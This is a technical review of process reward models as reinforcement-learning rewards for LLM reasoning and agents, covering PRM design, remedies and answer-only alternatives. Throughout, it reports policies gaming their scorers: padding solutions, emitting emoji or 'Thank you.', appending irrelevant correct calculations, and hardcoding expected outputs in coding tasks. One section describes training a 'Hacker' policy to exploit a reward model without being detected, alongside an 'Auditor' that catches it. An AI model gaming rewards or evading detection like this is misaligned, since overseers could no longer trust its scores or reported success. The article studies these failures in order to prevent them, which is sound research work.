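An audit tests a scorer on solutions from a policy that has never trained on that scorer's scores. Once training starts, every update makes highly scored solutions more likely, including those that score well only because the scorer is wrong. In several experiments, policies reached near-perfect scores while failing almost every problem.

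### Why a good ranker can be a bad reward

Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that earns full marks for a wrong answer. With best-of-16, the trick appears on about one question in 600, so it barely affects accuracy. In a training run that samples 4,096 solutions per update, it appears every two or three updates, and each time the update makes it more common.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between the reward that developers want, r*, and the one they can measure, r̃:

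Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the question and y the response. Early in training, the two rewards mostly rise together. Further training pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the measured reward can be high and the true one low.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, show how much damage this can do. Rewarding right answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding scores from a PRM trained on continuation-sampling labels lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and later passes lowered it further. Adding an ORM's scores instead made no difference, probably because the answer check already supplied the same information.

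The PRM gave even useless steps a positive score, and the reward was the sum of those scores, so every extra step increased the total. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained policy began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It later wrote steps containing only an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). The total reward was 146.42.

### Why borrowed labels leave more to exploit

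Borrowed labels come from solutions to another task, usually written by another model, so a scorer trained on them may be unreliable on some of the policy's outputs from the start of training. The scorer also inherits any systematic errors in the labels, which the policy can learn to exploit.

Source datasets also contain few examples of the worst outputs. PRM800K's annotators judged real attempts at problems, so a scorer trained on their labels has little basis for scoring a greeting, an emoji or a sentence repeated fifty times.

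The tricks that work depend on what the labels mean. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on AIME problems with PRM scores as its only reward. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success at each step. Its scores rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. Qwen's PRM identifies the first wrong step. Its scores reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks only validity would not penalize it.

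AIME problems were too hard for this policy, so the rise in scores is more informative than the low accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the Skywork gain came from wording. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy barely changed.

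In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise a PRM's scores for flawed solutions. On new problems, these tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's. Because a scorer can resist a deliberate attack and still fail in ordinary training, developers should also run a short trial of the training itself. These experiments all used mathematics scorers on mathematics problems, which is a fairly easy case for borrowed labels.

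### Four rewards from one set of step judgments

Rahman and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens when a policy trains on such a scorer. Their PRM had learned from majority votes on each step, made without an answer key. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they first taught to mark its steps with tags, using 113,000 worked solutions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems. For each problem the policy wrote 16 solutions, and a method called GRPO compared each solution's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

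advantage = (r − μ) / σ.

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The PRM writes a judgment of each step and then a verdict y on the whole solution, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Let k be the number of steps it accepts out of n. Let f be 1 if the solution has exactly one answer section, one boxed answer and nothing after it, and 0 otherwise. The team tried four rewards:

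- Verdict only: r = f × y.
- Step fraction: r = f × [0.4(k/n) + 0.6y].
- Selective advantage: the advantage comes from f × y, but a positive one applies only to accepted steps and a negative one only to rejected steps. All other steps get zero.
- Global step reward: each accepted step earns 1/n and each rejected step −1/n. The team normalises these rewards over all the steps in all 16 solutions, then credits each step with the sum from that step to the end. This part has a weight of 0.2, and the verdict-only advantage has a weight of 0.8.

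### Padding, merging and changing the subject

The step-fraction reward encourages padding. A failed solution with one wrong step gets 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 if it has five steps and 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 if it has twenty. The difference is small compared with the 1.0 for a fully correct solution, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem fail in this way, half with five steps and half with twenty. The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the long solutions get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. These advantages are as large as they would be if half the solutions were right and half wrong.

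In Rahman and colleagues' run, the reward and the number of steps rose together. One problem was to find the number bases in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Writing the two numbers in base 10 took two steps in the earlier solution and nine in the later one. Both solutions reached the right answer, so the extra steps only added length.

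Selective advantage led to even more padding when the team used it without a penalty on extra steps. The PRM missed most of the errors in very long solutions. Since a failed solution is penalized only for its rejected steps, a long one with few rejections received almost no penalty.

Global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy put its whole solution into one step. The cause is the normalisation, since the raw totals are equal: one accepted step earns 1, and ten accepted steps earn 0.1 each. If a group contained just these two solutions, the mean step reward would be 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.26. After normalisation, the single step would get +3.2. Each of the ten steps would get −0.32, so the first of them, which is credited with all ten, would get −3.2. Training would therefore favour the one-step solution and discourage the other, even though both are entirely correct.

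The worst failure occurred when Rahman and colleagues dropped the format checks and used the verdict alone. Within 50 to 100 updates, PRM rewards reached 1.0 and test accuracy fell to almost zero. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy worked out a walking speed, gave 2.5 as its answer, and then multiplied a small matrix by −½, a step unrelated to the problem. The PRM gave the response a full score because the matrix calculation was right. An ORM trained on the same data also failed, but not until about update 400.

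This trick may work because the scores depend too little on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question, the Qwen PRM's scores fell by only 0.07 on average.

### What the constrained rewards achieved

With the format checks in place, the verdict-only reward worked well. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests, both for the policy's single most likely answer and across 16 sampled answers. One version of the PRM explains each step judgment before making it.

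| Reward | Most likely answer | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Checking answers against a key | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM verdict, no explanations | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM verdict, with explanations | 47.4% | 45.2% |

Only the PRM that explained its judgments beat answer checking by a clear margin. Two of the six tests are AIME contests with 30 questions each, so one extra right answer in each would account for about a third of the 3.5-point lead in the first column. The similar lead across 16 samples makes luck a less likely explanation.

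An imperfect PRM can provide a better reward than an exact answer key, perhaps because it rejects some right answers that the policy reached through bad steps, which an answer key would reward. Rahman and colleagues credit the richer feedback from the explanations.

The 47.4% came from a reward based only on the PRM's verdict. The PRM judges the steps before giving its verdict, so those judgments can influence the reward, but individual steps earn no credit of their own. In a separate comparison on three of the tests, selective advantage reached 44.0%, against 41.1% for the verdict alone, 41.2% for global step reward and 38% for answer checking. The step-fraction reward did worst of the four. Rewarding individual steps can therefore help, but only after developers have closed the loopholes that let models game those rewards. A reward decided by coin flips left accuracy at 29.7%, so the gains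 did not come from the extra training alone.

### Crediting the worst step instead of the sum

Gao and colleagues' policy profited from padding because reinforcement learning normally credits each step with all the rewards from that point on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ is at most 1 and discounts later rewards. High scores for easy steps can then make up for a wrong one, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest score, then

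Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w.

Here is an invented solution with two planning steps and three steps that try to solve the problem, using γ = 1:

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plan | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3. Solve | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4. Solve | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5. Solve | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

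Summing the step rewards encourages the planning steps and discourages every attempt to solve the problem, so a policy can learn to plan and then stop. Cheng and colleagues saw this in practice. Using the minimum step reward instead discourages everything that led up to the worst step.

PURE needs little new code. It multiplies each score by a weight,

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums as usual. At the team's setting of T = 0.1, step 4 in the example would get 98% of the weight.

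Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies. When they summed the step rewards, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step reward instead, the PRM alone raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with answer checking. It also matched answer checking on one of the tests in about 30% as many updates.

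These results come from the best version saved during each run, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. The run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to fail at update 270. The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM gave these responses high scores. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score for an opening remark doesn't depend on whether a solution follows.

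Supplying answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one small test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The other two policies gained two and three points from the answer keys, which is probably a better guide to the benefit.

### Putting a ceiling on step rewards

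Gao and colleagues tried two other ways to stop padding from paying. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from each PRM score and removes anything left above zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0).

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.2 earns −0.5. Extra steps can no longer raise the total. However, any response without low-scoring steps, even an empty one, gets the maximum total of zero, so Clip still needs a reward for right answers.

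The Delta rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. For PRM scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps would not change that total.

When the PRM's step rewards were added to the reward for right answers, the model scored 30.3% on MATH with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. The rules prevented the collapse to 11.2%, but the PRM added less than one point even with both rules in place. When the team sampled answers instead of taking the most likely one, the gain was about one point, from 27.1% to 28.2%.

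A fixed penalty per step prevents padding only if it exceeds the score of a useless step. If such a step scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.5, each one still adds 0.4 to the reward. A penalty above 0.9 would stop the padding but would also discourage useful steps. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificially padded solutions, both length penalties and length normalisation could still favour the padded version.

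### Step rewards that preserve the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It uses a potential Φ(s), which is any fixed function of the current state s. For written reasoning, the state is the question plus the steps so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns

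F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

on top of the ordinary reward. When solutions have an end, as here, the potential of the finished state must be zero.

Take a solution that passes through four states, with γ = 1:

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write step 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Write step 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Write the answer and finish | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

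The 0.8 and the first 0.4 in the "after" column cancel the same numbers in the "before" column, leaving minus the potential of the question. The general result is

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀).

Every solution to the same question gets this total, regardless of what its steps are or how many it has. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a right solution ends up with 0.5 and a wrong one with −0.5, so the right solution still scores 1 more. Padding can raise the potential for a while, but a later drop cancels the gain by the end of the solution.

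The extra reward can still speed up learning. With γ = 1, each step's credit becomes the final result minus the potential Φ just before that step. If Φ estimates the chance of success, the policy gets more credit for succeeding from an unpromising position than from a good one. A PRM that predicts success, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a value model, can supply this estimate.

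Most of the step rewards described so far lack this property, because their totals differ between solutions:

| Step reward | Total over a solution |
|---|---|
| Sum of PRM scores | Grows with the number of steps |
| Step fraction | Depends on the share of accepted steps |
| PURE | Roughly the worst step's score |
| Clip | Depends on how many steps score badly, and how badly |
| Delta | The first step's score |
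| Potential-based | Minus the potential of the question |

Delta resembles a potential-based reward but subtracts in the opposite order, so each step's credit includes its own PRM score. Gao and colleagues gave right answers a weight of 5 and PRM scores a weight of 1. Suppose one step scores 0.9 and leads to the right answer half the time, while another scores 0.3 and does so 60% of the time. Their credits are 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and 0.3 + 3.0 = 3.3, so training favours the worse step. Like potential-based rewards, progress labels add up to a simple difference over a whole solution, which protects against this problem unless training credits each step with only its own progress and leaves out later losses.

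Potential-based rewards add no information about which answers are right, so they cannot replace an answer key or another trustworthy final reward. They are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but a poor potential can still slow training. If a method such as GRPO compares only the total rewards of solutions to the same question, the extra reward cancels out.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

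*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, using a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole training process. The paper adds that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and that DeepSeek's failed attempts do not prove the approach unworkable.

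For mathematics, code and logic, the company instead rewarded right answers and correct formatting. The first model it trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for the runs with PRMs, so readers can't tell how badly they failed.

The later successes with PRMs are consistent with DeepSeek's decision, because they come from much smaller models and shorter runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, while Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run failed after 270. Zheng and colleagues also rate outcome rewards as harder to game than PRMs, which tend to reward length.

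*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek's choice had another advantage, because step rewards might have prevented the model from learning to correct itself. This is plausible, since some open PRMs reject many solutions that contain a corrected mistake.

### Which remedy blocks what

Each remedy stops some tricks and leaves others open:

| Remedy | Blocks | Leaves open |
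|---|---|---|
| Format checks | Appended problems and multiple answers | Padding and errors inside a well-formed solution |
| Step penalties | Padding, if the penalty is large enough | Merging everything into one step |
| Gating by outcome | Tricks that end in a wrong answer | Padded or unsound solutions with right answers |
| Bounded rewards | Gains from piling up steps | Empty responses and overrated steps |
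| Refreshing the scorer | Tricks that have already appeared | New tricks and errors in the labelling rule |
| Auditing during training | Tricks like those the auditor has learned | Unfamiliar tricks |

Outcome gating, which gives step rewards only when the final answer is right, is the broadest protection against gaming where an answer key exists. But it removes the step signal from failed solutions, where feedback on what went wrong is often most useful. Using a PRM's verdict as the gate is weaker because a policy can game the verdict too, as it did with the matrix calculation. More generally, rewarding visible reasoning may change what a model writes more than how it reaches its answers.

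The developer refreshes a scorer by labeling some of the policy's latest solutions and retraining the scorer on them. Labeling these solutions with the original borrowed rule would repeat its systematic errors, so at least some of the new labels should come from people or an exact checker.

Another option is to limit how long the policy trains against a scorer. In a later stage of training its R1 model, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking.

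### Catching reward hacking during training

Developers can catch many of these failures by tracking solution length, the number of steps, and accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. The clearest warning is a rising reward with flat accuracy. The checks need to be frequent because training can collapse within a few updates. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores while also checking some answers. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. Giving such solutions no reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition measure missed.

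Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a second model to do the monitoring. They first train a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model without detection. Alongside it they train a classifier, the Auditor, to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good responses. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuine. When the real policy trains, its reward is

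R_gated = R × A^γ,

where R is the original reward and γ now sets how severe the gating is. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. These were the Auditor's average outputs for genuine responses and exploits that the reward model scored almost equally.

The team tested the method on coding tasks in which a model could cheat, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

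| Training | Responses that cheat | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model also used the Hacker's outputs, so the remaining 14-point gap suggests that checking each response during training has a benefit that repairing the reward model once does not. Still, the policy cheated almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

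An Auditor also needs training on the right kind of exploit. One trained on flattery detected excessive length fairly well but did little better than chance on cheating in code. Beigi and colleagues worked with reward models trained on human preferences between whole responses, so the method's value for PRMs is still uncertain. To adapt it, developers would need access to the PRM's internal activations and target-task solutions whose steps they already trust.

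## When answer-only supervision or a general-purpose judge is the better choice

Some developers can do without borrowed step labels, which need matching, auditing and protection against gaming. If answers can be checked, a scorer can learn to judge steps from answer labels alone. A general-purpose model can also judge each step without step labels from the developer.

### Splitting an answer score into step scores

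Yuan, Li and colleagues describe the best-known answer-only method, the implicit PRM, in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It uses two copies of one language model. The reference copy stays fixed, and the other copy trains on whole solutions with right or wrong answers. The score of a solution y is

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference copies give to the text, and β is a constant (0.05 in the experiments). Training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the score splits into one reward per step:

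rₜ = β log( π(sₜ | q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(sₜ | q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ).

Suppose a solution has three steps. Relative to the reference probability, the trained copy makes the first step twice as likely, the second an eighth as likely and the third equally likely. The step rewards are then 0.035, −0.104 and 0, and the solution scores −0.069.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the rewards up to step t add up to

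β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E averages over all the ways the reference copy could finish the solution. This total lies between the average and the maximum of the possible final scores, much as if someone had sampled continuations from every step. However, the equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the solution score, but not that they find errors.

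Training the implicit PRM takes little computation because it needs only answer labels. Labelling steps by continuation sampling took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM, yet the implicit PRM chose better solutions to competition problems. Adding the sampled step labels to its training brought no further gain. However, the training questions had to be relevant to the target task, so answer labels can also transfer poorly between tasks.

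A later comparison in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is less favourable. When both were trained on the same solutions, an implicit PRM was better at finding the first error than one trained on sampled step labels (an F1 of 32.5 against 27.8 on ProcessBench). But it was worse at choosing solutions, with an average accuracy of 49.6% against 53.8%, slightly below the 50.2% from majority voting. One likely reason is that the solution score is a plain sum of the step rewards, so training moves every step's reward in the same direction by the same amount. If only the last of five steps is wrong, training lowers the rewards of the four correct steps as much as that of the wrong one.

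PRIME, a 2025 reinforcement learning method, uses implicit step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME keeps learning these rewards from answer labels while the policy trains, and combines them with the reward for the final answer. To keep up with the policy, PRIME needs only more answer checks, not the new step labels an ordinary PRM would need. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says PRIME works only for tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, and extends the idea to agents by learning from pairs of attempts at the same task.

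### Learning which step to blame

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* introduces a method called learnable credit assignment, which tries to identify the step responsible for a failure. Its scorer outputs pₜ, the probability that the solution contains an error by step t. A weighted average turns these into one prediction for the solution:

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Training compares P with a single label for the whole solution. Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight in P, especially when α is small. If the steps' error probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, P is 0.88 with α = 0.2 and 0.66 with α = 1, while a plain average would be 0.53.

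Using the maximum failed when the researchers tried it, though it would be a more natural choice, since one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. Because the last probability already covers the whole solution, the scorer learned to use only that one and gave almost zero to every earlier step, which made it an ORM.

The weighted average can locate errors because correct beginnings also appear in sound solutions, where training pushes their error probabilities down. The researchers prove that with a small enough α, the true step labels give the lowest possible training loss. The proof requires that correct beginnings are not overwhelmingly more common in flawed solutions than in sound ones. That condition could fail on very hard problems, where nearly every attempt goes wrong.

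The scorer, trained only on final answers in mathematics, reached an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. This beats the implicit PRM's 32.5 but is well below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human step labels.

The result on the 14-subject data looks stronger, with an F1 of 46.01 against 49.45 for a scorer trained on every step label. But the whole-solution labels in this test came from existing step labels, not an answer key. A solution counted as flawed if any of its steps was labeled "incorrect", and the step labels were then discarded. The scorer therefore learned whether each solution contained an error, but not where. Checking against an answer key would have marked a solution like the one about Sam's bread as correct.

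Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning may do little harm. In mathematics, replacing 20% of the sound training solutions with flawed ones labelled as sound lowered F1 only from 64.3 to 62.0. On hard problems, though, flawed solutions can make up more than 20% of those with correct answers. Both 14-subject scorers were also far too strict, accepting only about a third of sound solutions.

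The method still needs a label for each whole solution in the target task, and probably a few step labels from that task to choose α. The best α was 1.0, 0.2 or 0.03, depending on the experiment, and the researchers chose 1.0 using human step labels from ProcessBench.

### Four kinds of scorer in 14 subjects

If the goal is only to pick right answers, an ORM may be enough. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares ORMs and PRMs on VersaPRM's training data, in which a language model labeled the steps. The researchers trained an ordinary version of each, which outputs scores directly, and a generative version, which writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. They averaged the generative scores over 10 such checks.

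In mathematics, with human step labels, the ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM. Across the 14 subjects, those two were about equal, the generative PRM did worst, and the generative ORM did best overall, with gains in every subject. The generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions from a different dataset. On medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM when one model wrote the solutions and roughly tied with it when another did.

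The researchers argue that errors in step scores build up over long solutions. This is easiest to see when a developer multiplies the scores, because the errors then add up on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are not too strongly correlated, a PRM's expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a limit that does not depend on length. The experiments used the minimum step score instead, but each extra step still adds another chance to reject a sound solution.

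The measurements support this argument better for generative PRMs than for ordinary ones. Both kinds did worse relative to ORMs as solutions got longer. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the ordinary PRM, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few subjects.

When the researchers also flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random, the ordinary PRM got much worse and the generative one held up well. The generative PRM's trouble came from its training data, because the researchers kept a written check only if all its verdicts, up to the first error, matched the step labels. If a check matches each label 90% of the time, 73% of three-step solutions pass this filter but only 21% of 15-step solutions do. The generative PRM therefore had few long solutions to learn from,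 and it gained least in the subjects where the filter had most changed the mix of solution lengths.

A third explanation is less convincing. The researchers tested the scorers on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and PRMs did badly. They describe these solutions as recoveries from error, but the Sam's bread solution would also qualify, and a PRM should reject it. The Qwen team used the same solutions to test whether PRMs detect faulty steps, and counted a rejection as a success where this study counts it as a failure.

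The ORMs also had better labels, since an answer key is exact and Zeng and colleagues estimate that only about 75% of the solutions in this dataset have correct step labels. The comparison shows that exact answer labels can beat noisy step labels, but it doesn't show how well accurate step labels would have done. The result still matters to the many people who can only borrow noisy step labels. The generative ORM's main drawback is speed. It took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as the ordinary scorers.

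### Do step labels have a statistical advantage?

Perhaps answer-only methods fall short because an answer contains too little information about the steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that this is not a fundamental obstacle. They fit a reward to every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to its known total, and then ask how well the fitted rewards predict the performance of a new policy. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

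H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n ),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

Standard guarantees for training with step rewards depend on the same C. The guarantees for total rewards are therefore no worse, apart from factors like H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. Going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies the bound by 8, and bringing it back down would take 64 times as many solutions.

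The theorem assumes that

- a single policy produced the solutions independently of one another;
- the total reward is exactly the sum of the step rewards;
- the true reward function is among those under consideration;
- the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next.

The last assumption makes the result powerful in robotics, where many different histories lead to the same state. In written reasoning, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions share a state only if they begin with the same words. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of entire texts. If a new policy is twice as likely to write each of 20 steps, C is about a million. Step supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither guarantee is much use in practice.

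The theorem also concerns only the total reward, which may not contain the information a developer needs to find the wrong steps in a solution with a right answer. It does not address whether ordinary training would find the right step rewards, which Jia and colleagues suspect is the source of any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision.

### Asking a general model about each step

A model trained only on final answers has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a judge to provide a training signal in such cases. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

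After each attempt, the judge receives the task, a log of the agent's actions and the final outcome. For every step it answers one question: did this step make progress towards completing the task? If p is the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps in the attempts at that task. Training adds this credit to the usual advantage. If μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.20, a step with p = 0.48 gets a credit of +1.65 and a step with p = 0.06 gets −0.45, even if every attempt failed.

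The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three methods, with and without the judge. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. GiGPO and GraphGPO also derive step credit from outcomes, by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The table shows success rates without and with the judge:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
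|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The judge's gains over GRPO are large, but training on outcomes alone can achieve much of the same improvement. Compared with GiGPO and GraphGPO, the judge added only two to seven points, and some of these gains are within the variation between training runs. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run.

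Although the judge relies on a single question, it also took work to set up. On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Training on these scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less. In a trial run, purchases per 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three updates. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. They also needed some step labels to set up the judge, though none for training, because they chose the WebShop question from four wordings using scripted attempts in which they knew which steps were right.

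A hand-written rule could not replace the judge. The rule gave credit to any new action that had an effect, and the agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 updates, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the judge.

The experiments used two simulated environments with simple rules and a small policy, so they don't justify the paper's title. No one yet knows whether one question per step would work as well for legal reasoning or long proofs.

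### Letting outcomes check the judge

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trust the judge less. Their method, ProVer, works on tasks where some attempts succeed but fewer than half do:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
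2. The system restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the current policy finishes the task eight times from there. It does the same from just after the segment.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, training adds the difference to the advantage of the turns in it.

If two of eight continuations succeed from before the segment and six of eight succeed from after it, the bonus is 0.5. The bonus is a progress label, but the system measures it only where the judge predicts it will be large.

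The team trained agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with search. Average scores over the three were:

| Method | 2B agent | 4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Credit directly from a judge's verdicts | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge's proposals with random segments, the 4B agent averaged 59.7%, no better than plain GRPO, so the choice of segment matters. On the search task, 62.5% of the judge's segments raised the success rate, compared with 19.5% of random ones. Using the stronger GPT-5.4 as the judge led to worse agents on all three tasks than using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each score comes from repeated tests of a trained agent, not repeated training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

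Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If a segment has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time with or without it, the measured difference will still be positive about 40% of the time. ProVer ignores negative differences, so these errors don't cancel out, and some useless segments get a bonus.

ProVer needs at least one successful attempt and an environment that the developer can rewind, which rules out tasks such as sending real emails. DM-PRM can learn even when every attempt fails, but mistaken verdicts go directly into training.

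### A source that nobody can inspect

A developer who uses a general-purpose judge is, in effect, still borrowing labels, but from an unknown mixture of source tasks. The judge learned to assess steps from its training data, and Fan and colleagues write of their judge that "we do not know its training data".

Label mismatch is harder to anticipate with a closed judge. Anyone who borrows labels from PRM800K can read its labelling instructions, but a closed judge comes with no such document. The judge's training data may include worked examples from ALFWorld and WebShop, which have been public for years, so it could do worse on a company's private task. The provider may also change the model between training runs.

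Using a general-purpose judge differs from ordinary borrowing only in degree, because a PRM trained on PRM800K also starts from a language model whose training data is mostly unknown. A judge also has an advantage over a fixed set of labels, because the developer can define a good step in the judge's prompt and change the definition if it doesn't work.

A developer who can't see where the judge's labels come from can't map them to the target task and has to rely on an audit. The audit matters most when the judge's verdicts are the reward. It matters less under ProVer, where a badly chosen segment mostly wastes some continuations.

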